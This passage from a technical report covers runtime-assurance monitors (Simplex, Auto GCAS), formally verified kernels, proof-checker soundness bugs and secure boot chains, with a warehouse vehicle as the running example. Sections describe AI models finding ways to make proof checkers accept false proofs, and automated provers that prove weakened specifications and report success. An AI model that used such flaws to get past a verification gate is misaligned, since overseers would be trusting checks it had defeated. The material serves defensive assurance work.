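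A second study used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which the team had adapted to handle many aircraft instead of two. The decision module required 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) between aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
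|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on long detours. Black-Box Simplex allowed much more direct routes because it intervened only when the aircraft risked breaking the 1,500-foot limit.

These results show that the logic works when the module's predictions are accurate. Both studies took place in simulation, and it would not take much wind to exceed a margin of half a foot. Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so for fifteen it would run less than four times faster than real time. The system chose new commands every two seconds, and at that speed it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight between choices. If the check takes too long, the module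 falls back on the stored plan, so the aircraft stay safe but the advanced controller loses control more often. The robots needed much less computing time. Allowing for sensor errors or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds with seven robots.

### Neural networks on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks to control two physical machines. In each, a hypervisor split one computer into two isolated parts. The network ran in one, and the decision module, the backup and the motor controls ran in the other.

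The first machine balanced a pole on a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds, the decision module combined the angles and speeds into a single index. The backup could restore balance from any state with an index below 1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards a fall, and the backup took over and steadied it. The network regained control once the index dropped below 0.1. A round trip to the network could take 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. If the network's output came late, the module could use the backup.

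The second machine is a small rover that drove down a 20-metre corridor, measuring distances with a laser scanner ten times a second. As obstacles got closer, the module limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the module sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and triggered the speed limits several times, but still reached the end of the corridor.

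The size of the safety zones at the rover's sides weakens the result. The researchers made them smaller than full speed would require, because larger ones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network can't command more than 1 m/s. But the safety argument then depends partly on that limit, which the simulated attack removed. One successful run doesn't show that the side zones are large enough without it.

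The rover's TCB is also much larger than its few distance thresholds, because the trusted part of the computer ran a reduced version of Linux, a robotics framework and the manufacturers' drivers.

### Auto GCAS

The advanced controller can be a human pilot, as it is with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

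Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex design that predicts the path its backup controller would fly instead of using a precomputed set of recoverable states. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path enters the buffer, the system takes over until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

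The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and pilots can switch it off, which one pilot said they would probably do after a single false activation. A 1995 study tested when an automatic pull-up would feel justified by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at their own limit of comfort. Based on the results, the developers decided that an activation was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up could still succeed.

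Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more after learning that it was 98% reliable. That would be poor reliability for the warehouse vehicle's decision module. If Auto GCAS misses a danger, a conscious pilot will usually pull up anyway, so the aircraft is no worse off than it would be without the system. The vehicle's planner provides no such backup, and a needless stop delays the vehicle by only a few seconds, so the vehicle's builder should put preventing collisions ahead of avoiding needless stops.

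### ModelPlex and ASTM F3269

A decision module can contain a programming mistake even if its designers start from a correct formula. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, reduces this risk by deriving the monitor from a model that has been proved safe. Engineers first model the machine's motion and the decisions its controller may make, then use a theorem prover to show that everything the model allows is safe. ModelPlex then turns the model into arithmetic conditions on measured values and produces a proof that a system meeting these conditions behaves as the model allows.

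For the vehicle, the model could permit any acceleration between −*b* and *a* while at least *D* is clear, and only full braking otherwise. ModelPlex derives a controller monitor that checks each command against this rule. It also derives a model monitor that checks whether the vehicle moves as the equations predict. If the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, its speed after 0.1 seconds should be 9.5 m/s. A reading of 9.8 would mean that the safety proof no longer applies to this vehicle on this floor. Real measurements never match exactly, so the model has to allow for a stated amount of error. A third monitor checks that the system will remain safe under disturbances of a stated size.

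ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the engineering of such systems. The first edition, from 2017, was the first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The second, from 2021, extends the practice to aircraft in general. Hobbs and colleagues report that the first edition built on Simplex and that the second also allows filters. The standard's design allows several backup functions, such as one to avoid the ground and one to avoid other aircraft, with a single module choosing between them. Such a standard gives developers and regulators a shared description, but the aviation authority still decides whether a particular aircraft may fly.

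### Failures and their signs

A correct decision module can still fail if the physical model it relies on is wrong. If spilled oil reduces the vehicle's braking from 5 m/s² to 2, stopping from 10 m/s takes 25 metres instead of 10. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, explains that a physical fault can change how a machine moves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. A model monitor detects the resulting gap between predicted and measured motion. But weak brakes show up only during braking, when it may be too late. The builder can assume poor brakes from the start and have the vehicle test them at low speed at the beginning of each shift.

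Corrupted sensing is harder to notice because the module's decisions look correct in its own log. A frozen sensor, for example, might report 15 clear metres indefinitely. Typical signs are a distance that stays constant while the wheels turn, a missing regular signal from the device, an impossible value, or a disagreement between two sensors. The right reaction depends on the machine. The vehicle should stop, but Auto GCAS must stay inactive, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose neural networks. It also proposes that the components that interpret sensor data report "unknown" when their confidence is low, so that the layers above don't treat a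 guess as a fact.

Late switching often results from testing the current state instead of the next one. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s with 10.1 metres clear. It could still stop, so a module that checks only the current state lets the planner continue. If the planner then accelerates for 0.1 seconds, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at 3.6 m/s despite full braking. Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction on their pole-balancing machine to save time. They judged the risk small because their estimate of the recoverable states was very cautious, and the omission caused no failure in their tests, but they advise other designers to account for the next step. Missed deadlines also cause late switching. To detect either problem, the module can log the spare distance at each handover. If that distance is sometimes close to zero or negative, the module is switching too late.

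Rapid switching occurs when the module returns control as soon as the state is recoverable again. The planner accelerates towards a shelf, the backup controller brakes for a tenth of a second, the planner accelerates again, and the vehicle lurches. Each handover may be safe, but the constant braking wears out the brakes and can overheat them, which makes the physical model wrong. Switching between two controllers can even make a machine unstable when each would be stable alone. The problem shows up as a high number of handovers per minute. The usual remedy is a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away, as with the pole-balancing machine's thresholds of 0.1 and 1.

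A backup may also be safe only briefly. If the module simulates three seconds ahead, it will accept a swerve that puts the vehicle in a forklift's path after four seconds. A plan therefore has to end in a state that stays safe without further action. The simulated robots' plans had to end with the robots moving in straight lines that never crossed, and the aircraft's plans had to end with every pair flying steadily apart. A handover that soon leads to another emergency is a sign that the backup was safe only briefly.

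### Machines without a safe fallback

When a machine can't brake to a halt, designers need some other state that it can maintain. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for fixed-wing aircraft and, for spacecraft, orbits that keep a safe distance from other craft. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, so circling only gives someone time to find a better solution.

Some fallbacks also need resources that the system must reserve in advance. Phan and colleagues designed a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery gets low, the backup for mission planning sends the rover back to the last charging station. This works only if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip did. The backup navigation controller guarantees this, but the advanced one doesn't, so both components have to switch to their backups together. If separate decision modules switched them independently,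 the rover could head for the charger on a route too long for its battery.

Fallbacks can also conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One modular design described by Hobbs and colleagues deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may break the other rule. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

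In some situations no action is safe. For example, a pump that delivers a drug to keep up a patient's blood pressure can do harm whether it continues or stops. A decision module can't prevent harm in such a state, so designers have to keep the system from entering it, or decide beforehand which harm is less serious.

Even where a fallback exists, it may have to do much more than a brief emergency maneuver. Auto GCAS can hand the aircraft back to a pilot after a few seconds. If the advanced controller were a faulty neural network, the backup might have to fly the rest of the route and land. That would make it nearly a complete autopilot, and developers would have to verify all of it or add software to check its plans in flight. If a simple controller can do the whole job well enough, Hobbs and colleagues advise against using runtime assurance, since it adds cost and more parts that can fail.

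## Establishing that the core is correct

A gate or decision module protects the vehicle only if its own code is correct. Careful reading isn't enough to ensure this, since reviewers missed 13 bugs in Sun's proof checker. A builder can instead prove the core correct with a theorem prover, although the prover must then be trusted too. The longest records of how well this works come from seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, and from the proof kernels inside theorem provers.

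### The seL4 microkernel

A microkernel is an operating-system kernel that does only the few jobs that need full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. If the vehicle's core can't have its own processor, a builder could use the seL4 microkernel to keep the core and the route planner separate on a shared one.

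seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created it. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. People wrote the proof by hand, and the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL checked it. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof alone at about 20 person-years.

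The proof connects several descriptions of the kernel. At the top is a specification of what each operation should do. Below it are a more detailed design, the C code and, on some processors, the machine code. Each link is a refinement proof, which shows that the lower description never does anything the upper one forbids. The proof has two parts:

- The starting states of the two descriptions match.
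- If states *s* (upper) and *c* (lower) match, and the lower description can move from *c* to *c*′, then the upper one can move from *s* to some *s*′ that matches *c*′.

By induction, every run of the lower description matches a run that the upper one allows. For the vehicle's decision module, the upper description might be "brake if the clear distance is less than *D*", while the C code compares two integers in millimetres. The proof has to cover every pair of integers, including those so large that adding them would overflow.

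Properties of the specification then also hold for the code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the specification guarantees that a program can't change data without permission (integrity), block others from using resources (availability) or learn their information (confidentiality). Extending the proof to machine code removes the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base.

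These guarantees apply only to a correctly configured system. If the builder gives the planner write access to the core's memory, seL4 will let the planner write to it. For some configurations, a verified program sets up access rights from a written description. Not every property holds on every processor, so an assessor should compare the vehicle's exact configuration with the Foundation's list of verified configurations.

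### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply. The right-hand column below shows how the vehicle could be affected if each condition fails.

| Assumption | Possible failure on the vehicle |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | The planner keeps kernel privileges after a call to the kernel |
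| 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts with the planner's memory overlapping the core's |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | An overheated chip changes a stored distance |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The core reads an outdated value |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A faulty driver makes the camera write its pictures over the kernel |

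Many devices, such as cameras, copy data straight into memory to save time, and the processor's memory protection doesn't cover those copies. The Foundation therefore requires the drivers of such devices to be verified too. A builder who adds a camera with an unverified driver adds that driver to the TCB.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. This assumption could fail because the kernel's own reads and writes go through the address-translation hardware that it controls. The team proved conditions that justify the assumption, but the prover can't confirm that the list of conditions is complete.

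The theorems also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly. The Foundation considers both much less likely to fail than the assumptions about the machine.

### What has happened since 2009

The team finished the proof of functional correctness on July 29, 2009. According to the Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since then. People did find small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel during that time, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found some in configurations without proofs, such as the multicore configuration.

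The Foundation has a stake in this record, but the claim is more credible because the code and proofs have been public since 2014 and the Foundation has been open about the other defects. The count covers only departures from the specification, not mistakes in the specification itself.

The same division appears in a recent release, seL4 17.0.0, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes as the result of fixing unverified configurations and auditing the code that the proofs leave out. Anthropic reported some of the problems. Attackers, including those using AI models, will look for flaws in the same places, so the vehicle's builder should spend the testing budget there.

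Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, has also extended the proofs. It completed a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors and, for RISC-V processors, proved the correctness of a version for real-time systems in which tasks of different importance share a processor. That version matters for the vehicle, whose decision module must run on time however busy the planner is. The correctness proof still had to be adapted to 64-bit Arm, so a builder who chose Arm at that point would have had the real-time version without its proof.

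### Why small cores cost much less to verify

In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues published measurements of 15,018 lemmas from the seL4 proofs and two other large projects. They measured the size of each statement by counting the concepts it relied on, including those inside definitions. Proof length grew roughly with the square of that size. Their earlier work had found that effort is proportional to proof length. If both patterns hold, a statement that relies on twice as many concepts takes about four times as much work to prove.

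A small core may be easier to verify partly because it needs fewer proofs. Proofs about a kernel rely on invariants, such as "no two programs own the same piece of memory", and every operation has to preserve every invariant. A core with 5 operations and 4 invariants needs 20 such proofs, while one with 10 operations and 8 invariants needs 80.

The square law describes individual lemmas in one prover, so it can't reliably predict the effort of verifying a whole core. Still, it shows that cutting features before verification saves more effort than the number of deleted lines suggests. For example, if the decision module takes only two numbers as input, the builder also avoids having to prove invariants about half-read route files.

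The first verified version of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, also fits the linear part of the pattern. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the prover Rocq, or about 14,000 lines per person-year. The rate for seL4 was about 10,000, although the projects used different provers.

### How a proof kernel works

All these proofs depend on a program that checks them. A theorem prover may contain hundreds of thousands of lines that search for proofs, and nobody expects all of them to be correct. In the 1970s Robin Milner's group at Edinburgh found a way to make mistakes in most of that code harmless, and used it in a prover called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). LCF's programming language has a data type for theorems, and only the functions in a small kernel can create a value of that type, so all other code has to call those functions to produce a theorem.

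HOL Light, a prover written in OCaml, has ten kernel functions for inference. One takes the theorems *s* = *t* and *t* = *u* and returns the theorem *s* = *u*, or an error if the two middle terms differ. A search program full of bugs can call this function any number of times with any arguments, and it may get no theorem or a useless one, but not a false one.

The kernel also has functions that add definitions, and these need just as much care. If a kernel accepted "let *n* be the number equal to *n* + 1" as a definition, anyone could subtract *n* from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. The OCaml compiler is also part of the TCB, because its type system stops other code from making up theorems.

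*HOL Light*, a set of lecture slides, compares this design with an approach named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, in which the prover writes out the complete proof and a separate, simple program checks it. Anyone can repeat the check later, on another machine and with their own checker. This suits a gate because the untrusted producer and the checker can run on different computers. Proof-carrying code and the Princeton checker work this way. The two approaches can also be combined. Isabelle, for example, follows the LCF design but can export proofs for a small external checker.

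HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of OCaml, Lean's has several thousand lines of C++, and that of Rocq (formerly Coq) has on the order of 20,000 lines of OCaml. Much of the difference comes from the logic. Rocq and Lean build data types such as lists and trees into the kernel, along with rules for computing with them, while HOL Light constructs these types from simpler parts outside the kernel.

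### The record of soundness bugs

A soundness bug in a proof assistant lets someone prove False, a statement that can never be true, and from it every other statement. Earlier versions of HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) all had such bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical ones going back to version 8.0, and in 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues put the average at about one a year.

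More bugs in Rocq came to light in 2026. Rocq sorts types into levels, called universes, to prevent paradoxes about types that contain themselves, and users can switch the check off within one module. VulnCheck's *rocq prover through universe checking state desynchronised after module close* reports that when such a module ended, Rocq restored the setting that users see but not a second copy inside the kernel, so the kernel went on accepting forbidden types. Red Hat (2026) recorded another bug in the code that checks whether recursive functions finish. For some nested functions, the code checked those that call themselves but not those that call each other. It therefore accepted a definition whose value equals its own successor, which is the contradiction *n* = *n* + 1.

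Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel to avoid this history, and nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a project to write and verify a Lean checker in Lean itself, exposed one in the kernel of Lean 4. In the summer of 2026, people began searching for soundness bugs with strong AI models. Between late July and mid-September, Lean's developers fixed eight in the kernel and the code around it.

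Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain programs that run during checking, and such programs already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. A gate should therefore treat a submitted proof purely as data and never run the producer's code alongside the checker. Lean provides a tool called comparator for this purpose.

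The next bug also got past comparator. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. For certain data types, if the type's contents never used a parameter, the kernel dropped it before checking it, so a meaningless expression in that position could go undetected. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

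Lean (2026) listed three more soundness bugs in its August notes, one of which also affected comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find another three.

These three pose little risk to mathematicians who check their own work, because each needs a deliberately constructed input. A gate is more exposed, since a program that searches for proposals the gate will accept may construct such an input without any intention to cheat, much as EURISKO found the loopholes in the naval war game. A core that nobody can update also keeps its flaws after they are published. A vehicle whose gate contained the Lean kernel of June 2026 would have had eight publicly documented ways around that gate by the autumn.

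### Simple kernels and fast ones

Several of these bugs came from features that make checking faster. The September notes in Lean (2026) describe one. The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal, but the test is incomplete and sometimes returns "no" for equal expressions. To save time, the kernel stored its "yes" results in groups. Once it had matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it also treated *a* and *c* as equal, even if testing them directly would have returned "no". The result of a test therefore depended on which tests had come before. A proof crafted to control that order made the kernel build a computation rule that disagreed with its own type, and used this to derive False. The developers replaced the groups with a plain list of the pairs already tested.

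Another bug was in Lean's runtime system, which counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it returned to zero after about 4.3 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a crafted proof could use this to make the kernel read memory that it had already freed.

The same trade-off had appeared in Rocq years earlier. Its command *vm_compute* evaluates expressions quickly by translating them into a compact code for a simple virtual machine. *A proof of false in Coq* exploited a translation error that occurred when a data type had more than 255 constructors (ways of building a value).

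Lean's fastest option, *native_decide*, accepts the result of running compiled code as a proof step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this extends the TCB from the kernel to the whole compiler, and that known compiler bugs have produced proofs of False. Errors can also enter through ordinary library code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a few nonsensical lines as a valid proof of the theorem. The error came not from the kernel but from a function that extracts substrings, whose compiled version behaved differently from its logical definition.

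The vehicle's gate checks perhaps one planner a day, so a slow check is acceptable. If the producer needs quick feedback while it searches, it can run a fast checker outside the TCB. The gate then only has to run the simple checker on the final proof.

### Using several checkers

A builder can also require two or more checkers to accept each proof. If all the checkers receive the same statement, an error in an added checker can only cause extra rejections. Lean's main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. The table shows how nanoda handled false proofs that exploited four of the bugs.

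| Fault in Lean's own checker | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Dropped an unused parameter without checking it | A version from a week earlier did; the current one did not |
| Reused stored answers about equality | No |
| Let a malformed expression skip a check on propositions | Yes, because it had the same bug |
| Let a reference counter overflow | No |

The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture combined two unrelated bugs. Lean skipped an expression, and the older nanoda examined it but failed to check a type name there. The proof used exactly that kind of expression. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both will accept one in ten thousand. That calculation doesn't apply to an adversary who can study both checkers and build one proof that fools them both.

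Checkers that share a design tend to share its mistakes. Lean4Lean's checker had the unused-parameter bug because its treatment of data types was a translation of the official code. An assessor should ask who wrote each checker, from what description, and with which libraries. Lean (2026) also advises anyone who must handle malicious proofs to keep the external checker up to date.

### Faults that verification missed

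"Verified" can mean anything from a proof that a program never divides by zero to a complete account of its behaviour. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick suggests asking how strong the proved property is, how far the model is from the real machine, and what the proof assumes. Most known failures of verified software trace back to one of these three issues or to code that the proof didn't cover.

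In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers for wrong translations using Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They found bugs in the middle stages, where most optimisation takes place, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. They found none in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time, but they did find bugs in its unverified front end, which reads the source text.

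In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocol to the operating system and the network, three in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

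AI-written software shows the same pattern. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes removing the theorems from the code and having another AI agent attack what remained. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could declare several exabytes of contents, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. The runs also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

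Some proofs rest on false assumptions about numbers. Computer Things describes informal proofs that binary search, a standard way to find an entry in a sorted list, is correct. The proofs treated whole numbers as unlimited in size, but on a real computer the sum of two large positions can overflow.

Another gap is that seL4's confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data but not information that leaks through timing. A program can sometimes learn what another program has been doing by measuring how long its own memory accesses take, since recently used data loads faster. Such leaks are a minor problem for the vehicle, because its core stores only the key used to check signatures, which isn't secret. The computer that signs updates needs more protection because it holds a secret key.

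Specifications can be wrong even when there is an official document to copy from. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) alleges that Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a US encryption standard, differed from the standard, and that the developers had told the prover to assume the relevant result instead of proving it. This is one side of a dispute in which Cryspen accused the critics of bad faith and published a long reply.

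Each kind of fault calls for a different search:

| Fault | How an assessor can look for it |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Read the final theorem and every definition it uses. Break the code on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Test the verified code against what users expect. |
| False assumption | List the assumptions, including those of the prover and runtime system. Test each on the real hardware, with extreme values and induced faults. |
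| Unverified surrounding code | Follow each input from the outside world to the first verified function. Send malformed data to everything along the way. |

Breaking the code on purpose is an easy way to find out what a theorem requires. If someone deletes the braking command from the decision module and the proof still passes, the theorem never required the vehicle to brake. Checking for assumed results is also easy, because provers can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

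### What AI-written proofs cost by late 2026

Language models have made proofs much less work to produce. Zhang and colleagues tested a small model on seL4's own theorems. The model has about 7 billion parameters and can run on local hardware, and it proved 51.67% of 660 important theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, but GPT-4 achieved it on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The smaller model also had help that the original seL4 team lacked, because its input included the relevant definitions and lemmas that people had already worked out.

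He and colleagues reached 77.6% with a system that combines a language model with a search through possible proof steps. When experts used it, their proof-writing effort fell by 71.1% on average. If the same reduction applied to all 20 person-years of seL4's proof, about 6 would remain, though nobody has repeated the project to test this.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger demonstration, in which one expert directing AI agents moved the verified core of the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The original files had 149,038 lines and the new ones 391,963. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction. When automatic work stopped, 471 of the 4,908 recorded proofs were unfinished, and the agents completed them while the expert supervised file by file.

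The work took six weeks, compared with three person-years for the first version of CompCert, but the agents were translating a complete set of correct theorems and working proofs. Comparing the times also leaves out the computing, which came to at least 83.5 billion tokens (word fragments that the models read or wrote).

Agents can keep changing code after it has been verified. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to improve the Lean version while preserving its correctness theorem. On 29 test programs, the compiled code was 11.7% faster than code from the original CompCert, measured by running time. An equal effort on the Rocq version gained 2.3%. The warehouse vehicle's producer and gate would work similarly.

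New software can be verified too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The programs run without an operating system and include an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. An engineer on Microsoft's SymCrypt cryptography library, quoted in slides from Lean (2026), said the team was verifying code "faster than we can write it".

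### Reading the specification

As proofs take less effort, more of the remaining work lies in making sure that they prove the right thing. In the CompCert project, for example, the agents translated the definitions and theorem statements before they began most of the proofs, and the files compiled without errors. The first audit then found that 1,091 of the statements had become "True". Any prover will accept a proof of "True", but such a proof establishes nothing about a compiler. Reviewing and repairing the translation eventually took about 59% of the recorded tokens.

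Errors that make a specification too strong are easier to notice than errors that make it too weak. One translated theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two of its conditions, which made it false. The agents couldn't prove it, looked for the reason and found a counterexample. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the correct one, so no failed proof reveals the error. An automated system that aims to finish as many proofs as possible will prove such statements quickly and report success.

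The prover also won't detect that a familiar symbol has been redefined. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines "+" on whole numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The standard tools accepted the proof, so a theorem that looked wrong was displayed as valid. The reader therefore has to trace every symbol back to its definition, not just read the last line of the proof.

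Even an accurate theorem may guarantee less than it seems to. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Two programs that copy their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so a reader needs other theorems to show that the output is smaller or follows the zlib format.

For the vehicle's decision module, the main theorem might be "if the clear distance is less than *D*, the output is a braking command". A reader should confirm that the formula for *D* uses the same unit of time as the clock, that the theorem is about the function the vehicle runs, and that the condition can occur. If a misplaced sign makes *D* negative, the clear distance is never less than *D*, and the theorem is true even of a module that never brakes.

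An AI model can help with this reading, as the reviewing agents did for CompCert, but it shouldn't be the model that wrote the specification, for the same reason that no program should approve its own changes. The CompCert agents could also compare each statement with the original. Wang and colleagues have no formal proof that the two versions correspond, so they rely on audits and on tests in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs. A new core has no original to compare with, so someone who knows the warehouse has to decide whether the theorem describes the behaviour the owner wants. A short specification makes that decision much easier.

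## Anchoring the core in hardware and build tools

A proof about the decision module's source code applies to a vehicle only if the program stored on the vehicle matches that source. Someone could replace the stored program, or a compiler could mistranslate the source. The builder therefore needs two chains of checks. The boot chain runs each time the vehicle starts and confirms that the builder approved the stored program. At each release, the build chain confirms that the approved program came from the proved source.

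### A boot chain, step by step

The boot chain begins with a program in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory writes into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. The chip also has fuses, memory bits that can change from 0 to 1 once and never back. The maker uses some of them to store a hash of a public key. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. When someone switches the vehicle on:

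1. The processor runs the ROM program.
2. The ROM copies the second stage, a small loader, from storage into protected memory. The loader comes with a public key, a signature and a version number.
3. The ROM hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.
4. It uses the key to check the signature on the loader.
5. It compares the loader's version number with a minimum recorded in the fuses and refuses anything lower.
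6. It hands control to the loader, which checks the operating-system kernel, the fixed core and the policy file in the same way.
7. The core starts the route planner.

Storing a hash of a public key instead of the key itself saves space in fuses, which can be written only once. Each key for P-256, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme, takes 68 bytes of this memory, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. A public key for the newer scheme ML-DSA-87 is 2,592 bytes, but its hash is only 32 to 64 bytes.

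Step 5 is there because old versions keep their valid signatures. If version 3 of the core has the wrong braking figure and version 4 corrects it, anyone who can write to the vehicle's storage could put version 3 back. BlackLotus, malware that researchers analysed in 2023, did this to fully updated Windows 11 computers by installing an old Windows boot program with a security flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier but had not yet blocked the old program.

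Fuse counters can run out. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, has 128 fuse bits for its firmware version. At one bit per increase, the minimum version can be raised only 128 times, so a builder should raise it only for fixes that matter to safety or security. The vehicle should also run a new version successfully before raising the minimum, because afterwards it can't return to the old version if the new one crashes. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, has separate commands for trying new code at the next start and for raising the minimum version, according to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*.

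The gate stores the hash of the last planner it accepted, and the core starts the planner in step 7 only if its hash matches. This planner needs no engineer's signature, because requiring one would prevent the vehicle from updating its own planner.

### Refusing code and recording it

The chain above is an example of verified boot, which refuses to run unapproved code. Measured boot lets any code run but records what ran. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it, then combines this hash *m* with a running record *R*:

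*R*′ = H(*R*, *m*)

H is the hash function and *R*′ is the new record. A malicious loader can add entries, but it can't remove its own, because the previous stage recorded the loader before running it. Finding further entries that bring the record back to an approved value is computationally infeasible.

To read the record remotely, a server sends the vehicle a random number, and the root of trust signs the record together with that number. The random number stops an altered vehicle from replaying an old report. The server then compares the record with the values for approved releases.

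Measured boot alone would let a vehicle with an altered core drive until somebody read the report. To stop it sooner, a builder can seal a secret, which means the hardware releases it only when the boot record has a particular value. For example, the motor controller could accept only commands authenticated with a sealed key. An altered core would never receive the key, so the controller would brake.

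Both methods check programs when they load. If an attacker exploits a bug in the core an hour later, the signature is still valid and the record still looks right.

### TPM, DICE, OpenTitan and Caliptra

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip, or an isolated part of a processor, that keeps the running record, signs reports and seals secrets. It only responds to commands, so it doesn't stop the processor from running anything, and it depends on the first stage to send accurate measurements. If the TPM is a separate chip, the wires connecting it to the processor are exposed. In 2024 a researcher read a disk-encryption key from these wires in a laptop in 43 seconds, using equipment costing less than ten dollars. The vehicle's motor key would need protection from the same attack.

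The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs much less hardware, essentially a secret unique to each device and a way to lock it. The ROM hashes the device secret together with the next stage's code, gives that stage the result as its own secret, and locks the device secret until the next restart. Each later stage does the same for its successor. Altered code receives a different secret, so it can't sign reports as the original code.

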